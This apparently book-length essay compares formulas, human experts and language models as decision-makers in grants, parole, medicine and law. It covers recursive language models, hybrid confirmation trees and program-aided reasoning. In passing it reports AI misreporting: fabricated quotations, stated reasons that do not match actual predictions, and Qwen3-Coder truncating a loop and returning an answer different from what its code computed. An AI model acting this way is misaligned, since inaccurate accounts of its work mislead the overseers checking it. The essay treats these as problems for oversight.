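An overseer can check much of this. The weights are public, so anyone can ask why checking facts counts double and see which applicants would gain or lose if it didn't. An ordinary program can search the transcript for the quotations and catch any that the model made up. The office can also have the model rate the same transcript ten times, or ask a caseworker to rate it without seeing the model's ratings, and see how much the ratings differ.

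The ratings are still direct judgments, such as whether blaming the computer deserves a 2 or a 1. If the applicant owned up to a serious mistake ten minutes later, only a person who reads the whole transcript will know that the model's quotation was unrepresentative. The quotation may also have had little to do with the rating. For example, the name of the applicant's university may have raised the rating, and the office could test for that by deleting the name and asking the model again.

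Written descriptions of each point on the scale help keep ratings consistent. Pederson describes a Canadian government assessment center that rated communication on such a scale. A 1 meant that listeners often had to ask the speaker to clarify, and a 5 meant that the speaker was highly articulate, dynamic and enthusiastic. The office couldn't copy this scale unchanged, because the description of a 3 mentions eye contact and gesture, which don't appear in a transcript. The Canadian scale also used 0 for "no evidence". If the office's formula added that 0 to the total, an applicant who was never asked about mistakes would score lower than one who blamed them all on the computer. It would be better if the program reported the missing rating so that someone could ask the question.

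### When judgment moves into the ratings

Critics can object that the formula only moves judgment to an earlier step. Someone at the grant office, for example, had to decide that a good caseworker checks facts. The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1970 that judgment enters at every stage, including the choice of what to measure and what counts as success. Dawes and colleagues concede that it isn't always clear where recording a fact ends and combining facts begins. A rating for staying calm with upset clients, for instance, may already sum up several answers.

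Ratings also contain errors, and *Consistency across Raters and Rating Procedures*, a textbook chapter, lists several kinds. In a halo error, one good impression raises all of a person's ratings. Some raters are too lenient or too critical with everyone, and some use only a narrow part of the scale. If the model gave an applicant a 4 on every cue because he was charming, the formula's total would reflect only his charm. The office could have a program ask about each cue in a separate call, without showing the model its earlier ratings. That should reduce the halo error, but the applicant's charm could still affect every rating because the model would read the same transcript each time.

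No formula can predict well from ratings that contain little information. Pennsylvania parole interviewers rated how likely each prisoner was to assault someone. Dawes and colleagues report that, among parolees who were convicted again, these ratings correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the new crime, while a yes or no for past heroin use correlated 0.45. Where a reliable record exists, as it probably does for an applicant's work experience, the office should use it instead of a rating.

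Pederson tested Sawyer's scheme at the Canadian assessment center, using two groups of 54 people. Supervisors rated them on five qualities after six months in their jobs, and Pederson compared how well four methods of collecting and combining the earlier information predicted those ratings. No method was significantly better than any other for any of the qualities. This is weak evidence against Sawyer, because a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, and very little predicted the ratings at all.

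Pederson's figures show a risk in fitting weights to small groups. For human relations, a formula fitted to several of the assessors' ratings correlated at 0.28 with the supervisors' ratings in one group. When Pederson checked the weights on people whose data had not been used to set them, the correlation fell to 0.13. A single rating of how candidates dealt with a manager's in-tray needed no weights and correlated with later decision making at 0.33 in one group and 0.27 in the other. An office that hires a few people a year would therefore do better to choose simple weights and publish them than to fit weights to its own records.

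A fixed list of cues also leaves out information. Dawes and colleagues answer that if experts think something important is missing, the statistician should add it to the formula and test whether it predicts anything, even if it is only an interviewer's general liking for a candidate. The grant office could add "overall impression" as a sixth cue and check after a few years whether it predicted which caseworkers did better.

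That won't help with a rare fact like Professor Glotz's broken leg. An applicant might mention that a previous employer fired them for faking records. None of the five cues covers this, so the applicant could still score 20. The model would need some way to flag the remark for a person, who could then decide whether to override the score.

### Programs that call a model on the pieces

Five cues may be enough for one interview, but some tasks involve more text than a model can read well. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and they often do worse as the text gets longer, even within the limit. The system in *Recursive Language Models* gets around this by keeping the text outside the model:

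1. The system stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the text is, shows it a short opening passage, and explains how to reach the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces. The code can call a language model on each piece, inside a loop if necessary, and store the replies.
3. Python runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of anything it prints. The model then writes more code.
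4. When the model marks a stored result as final, the system returns it. The model can also type out an answer itself.

One of the tests, OOLONG, suits this approach well. The model gets a long list of trivia questions and has to determine, for instance, whether more of them ask for a number than for a description. The questions are unlabeled, and labeling them takes some understanding of language, such as recognizing that "What does IOC stand for?" asks about an abbreviation. A program can then count the labels. In a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to list every pair of users whose questions meet some condition. In one case 131 users qualified, and a two-line loop can list all 8,515 pairs.

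The other two tests were CodeQA, which has multiple-choice questions about large collections of software code, and BrowseComp-Plus, which has questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. The table gives results for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, with the smaller GPT-5-mini reading the pieces. Both missing and wrong pairs lower the OOLONG-Pairs score.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
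|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text itself | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 writes code that can't call a model | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 writes code that can call a model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. On that test and CodeQA, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model, and an ordinary coding agent did just as well. OOLONG is a better test of splitting the work because GPT-5 could read the whole text. Code without model calls did worse than GPT-5 alone because it relied on keywords to guess what each question was about. Code with model calls did better than either, but cost an average of 43 cents per task, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone. OOLONG had only 50 tasks, though,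 so a 12-point lead is a difference of about six tasks.

Splitting a task badly can produce worse results than leaving it whole. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. With Python and model calls, its score rose from 54% to 87% on logic and from 37% to 93% on chess, but fell from 26% to 6% on mathematics and from 40% to 11% on computer science. The researchers then told it to have one call list the subproblems, send each to a separate call, check the replies, and do none of the mathematics in Python. Its scores rose to 32% in mathematics and 46% in computer science, slightly above those of the model alone.

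An overseer benefits from having a record of the code and the calls. In one OOLONG task, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder was told to compare two types of question in a list of 3,182 without estimating. Its final loop stopped after 1,000 questions. The answer was correct, but anyone who reads the loop can see that it was an estimate. If the model had read the list and replied directly, nobody could have known how much of the list it used.

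The record can also mislead someone who assumes that the code produced the answer. In an OOLONG-Pairs task, Qwen3-Coder built its list of pairs in Python and stored it, then repeated the work five times. In the end it typed out a different, wrong answer without using anything it had stored. An overseer therefore has to check that the system returned the answer the program computed.

### A second opinion when two answers differ

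A rule can also have two methods answer the same question separately and use a third only when they disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability $h$ and the machine with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. The chance that the final decision is right is

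$$hm + h^2(1-m) + hm(1-h)$$

In the first term, the person and the machine are both right. In the second, only the person is right, and the second person agrees with them. In the third, only the machine is right, and the second person agrees with it.

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right about 83% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168), compared with 78% for a majority vote of three people. The tree requires 1.38 people per case on average, while the vote requires 2.42, even if the third person votes only to break ties.

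The tree is more accurate than the machine here because its answer differs from the machine's only when both people disagree with the machine. When two people who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer, they are right 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the time, compared with 80% for the machine. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the tree would be right only 87% of the time, because the people would outvote the machine too often.

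Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of decisions. Dermatologists had looked for skin cancer in two sets of images, and members of the public had tried to spot deepfake videos, forecast world events (two sets) and predict which defendants would be arrested again. The machines ranged from a formula with two inputs, age and number of earlier crimes, to neural networks and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in all six sets. The improvement ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one set of skin images. The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

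But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six. The machines were better than the people, and the two tended to make some of the same mistakes, which left less for a second opinion to correct. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

An institution might still want the tree if the law or public opinion requires a person to take responsibility for every decision, because at least one person always chose the answer that becomes final. The institution can also choose which kind of mistake to reduce. If a hospital sets the machine to call more moles cancerous, the tree will miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. If the machine calls every mole cancerous, a patient is cleared only when both doctors judge the mole harmless.

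The researchers assembled these results from decisions people had made separately, so none of those people knew they were breaking a tie. A doctor who knows a colleague and a machine disagree may look harder at the image or simply side with the machine.

### Choosing the split

Deciding which cases get a second opinion and which pieces go to a model is also a judgment, but if people make it once for all cases, they can test it. Berger and colleagues chose the machine's threshold using four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the tree still outperformed the majority vote. In *Recursive Language Models*, the model decides how to divide the work for each new task. GPT-5 made around ten calls for tasks on which Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. An office that found a good way to divide its work could save it as a program and reuse it.

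Even a well-tested rule can send the wrong cases for review. In the example with 70% and 80%, the first person and the machine are both wrong in 6% of cases. Nobody reviews these cases, which make up about a third of the tree's errors.

If a caseworker at the grant office decides that the $2,000 the aunt called a loan is income, and enters $40,500 into the program as the family's income, the caseworker and the program will both refuse the family. Their agreement isn't evidence that the loan wasn't genuine, because the program's result depends on the caseworker's decision. To get an independent second opinion, the office would need another person, or a model, to work out the family's income from the file without seeing the first figure. It could also review a random sample of the cases in which the results agreed.

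## Whether AI judgment has the weaknesses of expert judgment

The evidence that formulas match or beat experts comes from studies of people, who forget things, get tired and weigh the same fact differently on different days. A language model doesn't get tired, and developers fit it to data statistically, much as an actuary fits a formula. So the experts' record may be a poor guide to the model's. But the model learned partly from what experts wrote, and it probably had little more feedback about parolees than the prison psychiatrists did. Researchers have recently begun to repeat Meehl's comparison with language models in the expert's place.

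### Seven models read parole hearings

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with the predictions of a machine learning model trained on 91 administrative variables from 4,000 cases. GPT-5 beat that model without being trained on arrest outcomes for this task.

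The trained model that GPT-5 beat was probably a good one. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) describes a model with the same number of variables, including age, sentence and arrest history, trained on 4,168 men released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest within three years and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial. If GPT-5 beat the 2022 model or something close to it, it beat a better formula than most courts have.

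The test covered only 113 people, though. If about 40% of them were rearrested, an AUC near 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The gap between two methods is less uncertain than that when both predict for the same people, because an unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores. But the best of seven models will tend to look better than it is, which is why Meehl distrusted the best of 14 counselors. Someone should repeat the comparison on a much larger set of hearings before a parole board relies on it.

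GPT-5 and the trained model also had different facts. The trained model had only recorded data, while GPT-5 had whatever came up at the hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can use things missing from the recorded data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that irrelevant things like fatigue can also sway the judge. GPT-5 may have done better because it weighed the facts better or had better facts.

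Some evidence suggests that the text itself helped. *Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings*, by Nath, Hong and colleagues, studied between 80,000 and 120,000 written messages in which residents of low-security correctional facilities praised or corrected each other. A language model turned the messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Predictions of reoffending that used the embeddings were 30% more accurate than predictions based only on facts recorded before the residents arrived. A formula can therefore use text too, once a model has converted it into numbers. To find out why GPT-5 did better, researchers would have to give it the 91 variables and give the trained model the transcripts.

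Even if better facts explain the whole result, the result is unusual. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues combined, the human experts also had more information than the formula, but they rarely beat it.

New York's parole commissioners may be another example of experts who collected useful information and made little use of it. Laqueur and Copus (2022) found that the men the board released and the men it refused had similar predicted risks. By their conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. The law lets the board consider more than risk, so this doesn't prove that the commissioners predicted badly. But if hearings like these contain enough information for GPT-5 to predict better than a good formula, the commissioners had that information too.

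### Reasons that don't explain the prediction

Laqueur and Copus write that actuarial rules generally need structured data, miss rare details of a case, do poorly where records of outcomes are scarce, and can't give reasons for an individual decision. A language model seems to avoid all four limits. GPT-5's result supports the idea that a model can predict from free text without a large set of past outcomes. But GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

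Suppose GPT-5 writes that a man is low-risk because he has a job waiting. If that is the reason, it should give other men with jobs waiting a lower risk than similar men without them. If it doesn't, a man who has been refused parole could spend two years arranging a job without changing his predicted risk. The earlier experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what changed their answer. GPT-5 has this problem but predicts better than the formula, so a parole board might have to choose between a more accurate prediction and one it can explain.

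Human experts also need to be tested before they can claim this advantage. The nurses who spotted infected babies couldn't at first explain how they did it, and a parole commissioner's written reasons may not be the real ones. A model is easier to test, because researchers can change one line of a transcript and run the model again.

### Where models added little or lost

Older models did less well at predicting reoffending. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested three on data about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. The models were no more accurate than people or COMPAS, and their answers were closer to the people's than to COMPAS's.

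*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reports a weaker result. It tests whether a language model's predictions add anything to what a statistical model can already get from the recorded facts. One of its data sets covered 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003. When asked whether each defendant would reoffend, gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and older models, answered no for all of them.

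An answer like that can still look accurate if few people reoffend. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) also warn in *Predicting the Court* that conventional measures overstated how well four leading models forecast US Supreme Court decisions.

Lowe and colleagues then showed gpt-4o-mini pairs of defendants and asked which of the two was more likely to reoffend. They scored each defendant based on how often gpt-4o-mini picked them. A statistical model had given the defendants in each pair similar risks, so the scores could help only if gpt-4o-mini picked up something the statistical model had missed. The nearly 100,000 comparisons cost $6, and the scores did not detectably improve on the statistical model's predictions.

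The model's one-sentence explanations help show why. It mostly relied on past arrests and convictions, which often predict reoffending but didn't in this group. In lens model terms, it weighted the facts wrongly for these people. Fitting a formula to local outcomes could have shown that criminal history was little use here. The explanations also seem to have been roughly true, since the model's scores were more closely related to criminal history than to anything else. So a model can explain its predictions fairly accurately and still predict badly, while GPT-5 did the reverse.

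The same small model was much more useful with text. It read the titles and abstracts of 1,248 scientific papers from 2007 and compared papers from the same journal, first on likely citations and then on ten qualities such as writing and the value of the contribution. For papers in *Science*, adding all these scores to a statistical model improved the precision of the researchers' estimates as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. In a study of algebra students that already included an earlier test score, the small model's predictions improved precision only as much as adding about 3% more students would have.

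In all five journals, the model's ratings of ten separate qualities helped more than its direct prediction of citations. Similarly, the pathologists who studied Hodgkin's disease gave useful ratings of individual features but poor overall judgments. Comparing direct predictions with formulas may therefore understate what a language model can contribute.

Newer models have also done worse than simple statistics. *HARBOR* (Siddhant, 2025) compared four of them with logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for predicting categories. The four models were given 16 facts about a patient's month, such as hours of sleep, number of steps and scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires. They had to predict how the patient had rated their own mood, from −3 for severe depression to +3 for mania.

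| Method | Exactly right | Exactly right, majority of five attempts | Correlation with patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54% | – | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 33% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.1 | 27% | 31% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 26% | 0.79 |

Three of the models put the months in nearly the right order, as their correlations show, but often chose the wrong number. The regression had an advantage because it had trained on 48 other months from the same three patients, so it could learn how they used the scale. When Siddhant tested it on patients it hadn't trained on, its accuracy fell to 41%, still above the language models' accuracy, which fell to between 19% and 25%. In the original test, showing the language models the 48 training months raised their accuracy only to between 30% and 37%.

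These figures are rough because they come from 48 test months from three people. Siddhant also works for a company and was introducing a specialized language model, HARBOR, which scored 69%. That score suggests that the other models had trouble because they lacked suitable training, not because of a weakness all language models share.

In medicine more generally, Brown, Yan and colleagues found in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* that machine learning models trained on local health records predicted better than language models. On doctors' written notes, however, recent models such as GPT-5 have outperformed smaller language models trained for the task. Language models tend to do worse than formulas when each case has already been reduced to a row of numbers and there are enough past outcomes to fit a formula. An office with that kind of data should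 probably still use the formula. If it has long letters and few recorded outcomes, the case for direct judgment by a model is much stronger than the case for expert judgment was in 1954.

### Diagnosis without a list of answers

Meehl left open-ended questions to experts, but language models can now attempt them too. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both had to decide what to ask and which tests to order in each simulated case. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the physicians on 36%, even though the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

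The emergency cases matter more for ordinary practice, because a generalist may never see most of the diseases that a medical journal picks for their difficulty. The cases were simulated, so neither side could notice that a patient looked gray or winced on sitting down. Such signs may have given doctors their advantage over the older intensive-care scores.

This study compares two kinds of judgment. An actuarial table couldn't have been used, because the possible answers weren't limited to a short list and the available facts depended on what each side chose to ask. The result undermines the idea that open-ended questions must go to human experts, but it isn't evidence that direct judgment beats a formula on questions suited to one.

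### Three kinds of error

Both people and models can be inconsistent, biased, or wrong about the same cases every time, and these problems need different remedies. Suppose a model predicts how many months' rent each family in the rent version of the grant will miss. For family $i$ on attempt $t$, write its prediction as

$$p_{it} = y_i + b + e_i + n_{it}$$

- $y_i$ is the number of months the family actually misses.
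- $b$ is bias, an error in the same direction for every family.
- $e_i$ is the remaining error for this family that comes back on every attempt, perhaps because the model misunderstands seasonal work or because of bad luck that nobody could foresee.
- $n_{it}$ is inconsistency, which changes from one attempt to the next.

If the last two are independent and average zero, and the office averages $T$ attempts for each family, the expected squared error is

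$$b^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{T}$$

If the bias is half a month and the other two errors each have a standard deviation of one month, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25 for a single attempt and 1.35 for the average of ten. If the office learns from past outcomes that the predictions run half a month too high and subtracts the difference, the error of the average falls to 1.10. More attempts cannot reduce it below 1, because every copy of the model makes the same error about the same family.

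In Siddhant's study, taking a majority vote over five attempts at each mood prediction improved the four models by only three or four percentage points and left them far behind the regression. The models repeated most of their errors on every attempt.

### Inconsistency

Inconsistency caused much of the error in the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians, and AI models are usually more consistent. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's.

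Models are harder to evaluate as judges when there is no correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used judges' average sentence as a benchmark, and every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did. Being closer to the average doesn't mean being closer to every plausible correct sentence, though the article argues that it does. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and six years and a model gives five. The model is one year from the average, while the judges are 1.33 years from it on average. If the right sentence is two years, though, the judges are wrong by an average of two years and the model by three. The result is good evidence that the models would reduce differences between courtrooms, which is valuable in itself, but weaker evidence that their sentences are right.

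A model's judgment can change more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. Lowe and colleagues noticed that gpt-4o-mini slightly preferred whichever of two cases came first, so they asked about every pair in both orders. When GPT-4o compared other models' answers, rewriting the answers as lists reversed 39.4% of its choices, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticizes experiments in which language models interpret legal texts, calling their results brittle and often arbitrary.

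An office could use one carefully tested prompt for every family, which would remove the differences between prompts. But that wouldn't show that the prompt's wording was right. The model also reads the families' letters, so its answers could still differ when two families tell the same story in different words.

### Bias

An expert or model that is consistently too harsh will look reliable if only consistency is measured. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study with invented case files, people and models used the same structured guide to assess how dangerous offenders were. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, but they consistently gave higher risk scores. They concentrated on offenders' histories and often recommended more intensive supervision.

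Invented cases have no outcomes, so nobody can tell from them whether the models were too strict or the people too lenient. Where outcomes are available, an office can correct a constant bias with simple arithmetic. But it can't assume that the same correction will suit every model or question, since gpt-4o-mini was too lenient when it predicted that none of the defendants in Washington would reoffend.

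Models can also share a human bias. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice to someone who could make more money by breaking a contract, even after fully compensating the other side. Some contracts contained a clause that set the compensation in advance. People are more willing to break a contract with such a clause, as if it gave them permission, and the models were also more likely to recommend breaking one, by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

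### Errors that every copy shares

Rizner's experiment also shows how much can depend on the choice of model. Given the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All three correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would become profitable, about $2,001, so they probably differed in their values rather than their arithmetic. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised that rate by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

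Lawyers disagree about this question too, but different clients consult different lawyers. If a million people ask one model, they all get advice based on the same view of what a promise is worth. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, recommends checking important advice with several systems and disclosing which one was used.

Shared errors also weaken appeals. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse one eligible family in ten, and that one caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A second caseworker who hears the appeals will wrongly refuse one in ten of those families again, so 1% of eligible families are refused twice. If a model wrongly refuses the same tenth of families every time, asking it again corrects nothing, and 10% are refused twice. Real caseworkers share some misunderstandings, so the true difference is smaller.

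A standing program also repeats its errors across cases, but the office can fix the faulty line. With a model, the office may not know what caused the error. Disagreement between people can also reveal a problem before anyone appeals. When judges decide similar cases differently, a higher court can see that the law is unclear. If every courtroom used the same model, it could decide these cases the same way each time without anyone noticing that the law was unclear.

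### Whether models depart from rules

The broken-leg argument for direct judgment assumes that a decision-maker who notices an unusual fact will act on it. Several experiments suggest that language models often don't act on such a fact when it conflicts with a legal rule.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, using materials from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The experiment varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the reverse of the result for the judges. Law students had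 behaved much like GPT-4o, and Posner and Saran could not make the model act more like a judge by changing its instructions.

Posner described another experiment in a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner thinks this may also be a weakness, and asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. In his view, models learn from published opinions an "official story" of law that leaves out much of what influences judges.

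Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law largely ignored justice and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules, while people balanced the two. The models were somewhat more flexible when asked to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding the case themselves. So they seem able to predict some of the ways judges bend rules, but don't normally apply this in their own decisions. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

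Posner and Saran count the judges' flexibility as a strength, because a judge can set aside a rule that would produce a bad result. That is sometimes true, but their experiment can't show that it was true of these judges. A sympathetic description may have given them information that mattered for justice, or it may have misled them, as a frightening recent case misled the less skilled bail judges. Most of the bail judges whose overrides could be scored against later events would have done better to follow the algorithm, but no later event can show whether a judge decided the war crimes appeal correctly.

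For the grant office, the findings weaken one of the main reasons to prefer direct judgment to a program. A model told to apply the rule might read that $3,000 of a family's income was insurance money for a burnt kitchen, understand what that means, and still count it. If told to do what was fair, it might stop enforcing the savings limit. The office could write instructions for when the rule's purpose should override its wording, but it would have to think of the exceptions in advance, as a programmer does.

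## What running a program adds to accuracy

Running code can help a model on one kind of problem and hurt it on another. In the tests of recursive language models, for example, using Python and model calls greatly improved GPT-5.2's results on chess but made its results on mathematics much worse. These results make more sense if we separate deciding what to compute from computing it.

### A bakery's loaves

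Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, introduced program-aided language models with a problem about bread. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? In their example, a model reasoning in prose adds up the sales and then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. With their method, the model writes a program like this one:

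```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter correctly returns 74. To get such programs, Gao and colleagues showed the model a few solved problems with code in place of the usual reasoning. They omitted the final answers so that the model would leave the calculation to the interpreter. On GSM8K, a large set of grade-school word problems, this method raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model, from 65.6% to 72.0%.

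The bakery problem is a slightly odd example to use in support of the method, because the arithmetic in the prose answer was correct. The model subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them, and a program with the same mistake would also have output 62.

Running a program helped more when the numbers were large. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when the model reasoned in prose, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. They compared the prose reasoning for both versions of 25 problems and found it nearly identical in 16. In those cases the method was still right, but the model made arithmetic errors.

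On the ordinary problems, voting could partly replace the interpreter. When Codex attempted each problem 40 times and its most common answer was scored, prose reasoning reached 78.0% and programs 80.4%, narrowing the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but 40 attempts take far more computation than running a short program once.

### One program, two executors

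Prose reasoning and a program that Python runs differ in both the notation and the executor. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two by having Codex write code and work out the result itself, and its accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 23.2%. Tong and colleagues made the same separation on a much larger scale, with six models attempting each of 1,113 problems three times with each method. The problems came from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and hard optimization tasks such as finding the shortest round trip.

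The models were right 17.21% of the time when they reasoned in prose and 17.37% when they wrote code and worked through it themselves. When Python ran that same code, they were right 48.84% of the time. The first difference is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61 points). The second is about 31 points, and it breaks down as follows:

| | Model's own run right | Model's own run wrong | Total |
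|---|---|---|---|
| Python's run right | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Python's run wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

Accuracy rose from 17.37% to 48.84% when Python ran the code instead of the models working through it themselves. Python gained 33.08 points on questions the models got wrong and lost 1.61 on questions they got right. Both used the same code, so the notation can't explain the gap. When the code was right, the models reached the right answer by working through it only about a third of the time (15.76 out of 48.84). When the code was wrong, they still got the right answer in about 3% of cases, perhaps by ignoring the code and answering the question directly.

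On these tasks, the benefit came from reliable execution. Code was still necessary because an interpreter can't run prose, but writing in code didn't make the models reason better. Tong and colleagues also translated programs back into prose and gave a model that prose along with the question. In their main comparison, the translated prose helped about as much as reasoning originally written in prose. But in a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translated prose always did worse, by 4.5 to 13 points, so either the code or the translation may lose something useful.

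The interpreter couldn't correct mistakes in the programs. About 70% of the failures were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and programs that took too long.

The 31-point gain is an average over an unusual mixture of tasks, all with a single checkable answer that Python can compute. Running the code raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7% on the hardest optimization problems, but only from 5.0% to 7.5% on a group of simpler tasks, such as searching for a piece of text. Every method scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, some of which involve sorting. These models can write a sorting program, so the zeros may be due more to how the researchers posed or scored those tasks than to the methods.

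The six models were also mostly small or old. Tong and colleagues tried two stronger models on 350 of the problems. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, scoring 42.6% with prose, 41.4% working through its own code, and 54.0% when Python ran the code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but its result is inconclusive because these percentages cover only 330, 158 and 138 answers. If the missing answers counted as failures, prose would beat executed code by about 50% to 31%.

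### A simple account of the errors

A program-mediated answer is right if the formalization is right, because the interpreter makes practically no mistakes of its own. For direct judgment, the model needs a correct plan and must also carry it out correctly, unless it reaches the right answer by some other route. Tong and colleagues write the difference between their two executors in this way, and a small extension covers prose as well:

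$$A_{\text{program}} = f \qquad\qquad A_{\text{direct}} = p\,x + (1-p)\,r$$

- $f$ is the chance that the model writes a program that gives the right answer when run.
- $p$ is the chance that its plan for answering directly is right.
- $x$ is the chance that it carries out a correct plan without a slip.
- $r$ is the chance that it gets the right answer despite a wrong plan.

If planning in prose and writing a program are equally hard, $f = p$, and the program is more accurate unless lucky recoveries make up for the slips. This was roughly the situation in the three-way experiment, where $x$ was about 0.32 and $r$ about 0.03. But a program has to state everything, including conditions that a reader of prose would take for granted, so $f$ may be lower than $p$. Ignoring recoveries, the program is then more accurate only if $f/p > x$.

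Each additional step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability $s$, independently of the others, then the probability of getting all $n$ steps of a plan right is $x = s^n$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model applying the grant rule plans correctly 95% of the time, writes a correct program 90% of the time, and gets 1% of steps wrong. The rule takes four steps, which are one multiplication, one addition and two comparisons. Direct judgment is right 0.95 × 0.99⁴ = 91% of the time, slightly more often than the program at 90%. Now suppose the office calculates income as the average of twelve monthly payslips. This adds eleven additions and a division, for a total of 16 steps. The accuracy of direct judgment falls to 0.95 × 0.99¹⁶ = 81%, while the program's should stay near 90% because averaging is easy to write in code.

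A better model might make an error on only one step in a thousand. It would then be right 93% of the time on the 16-step version, and direct judgment would remain more accurate than a program up to about 54 steps. Better models can therefore raise the number of steps beyond which programs are more accurate, without eliminating that threshold. They may also write better programs, which would lower it.

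Real slips aren't independent, and a model that checks its own work can catch some of them. A system can also repair some faulty programs. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) returned error messages to GPT-4o when its programs had syntax errors. On the word problems with large numbers, its accuracy with the logic language Prolog rose from 49% with one attempt to 71% with up to ten. This method can't fix a program that runs normally but returns the wrong number, because the program produces no error message.

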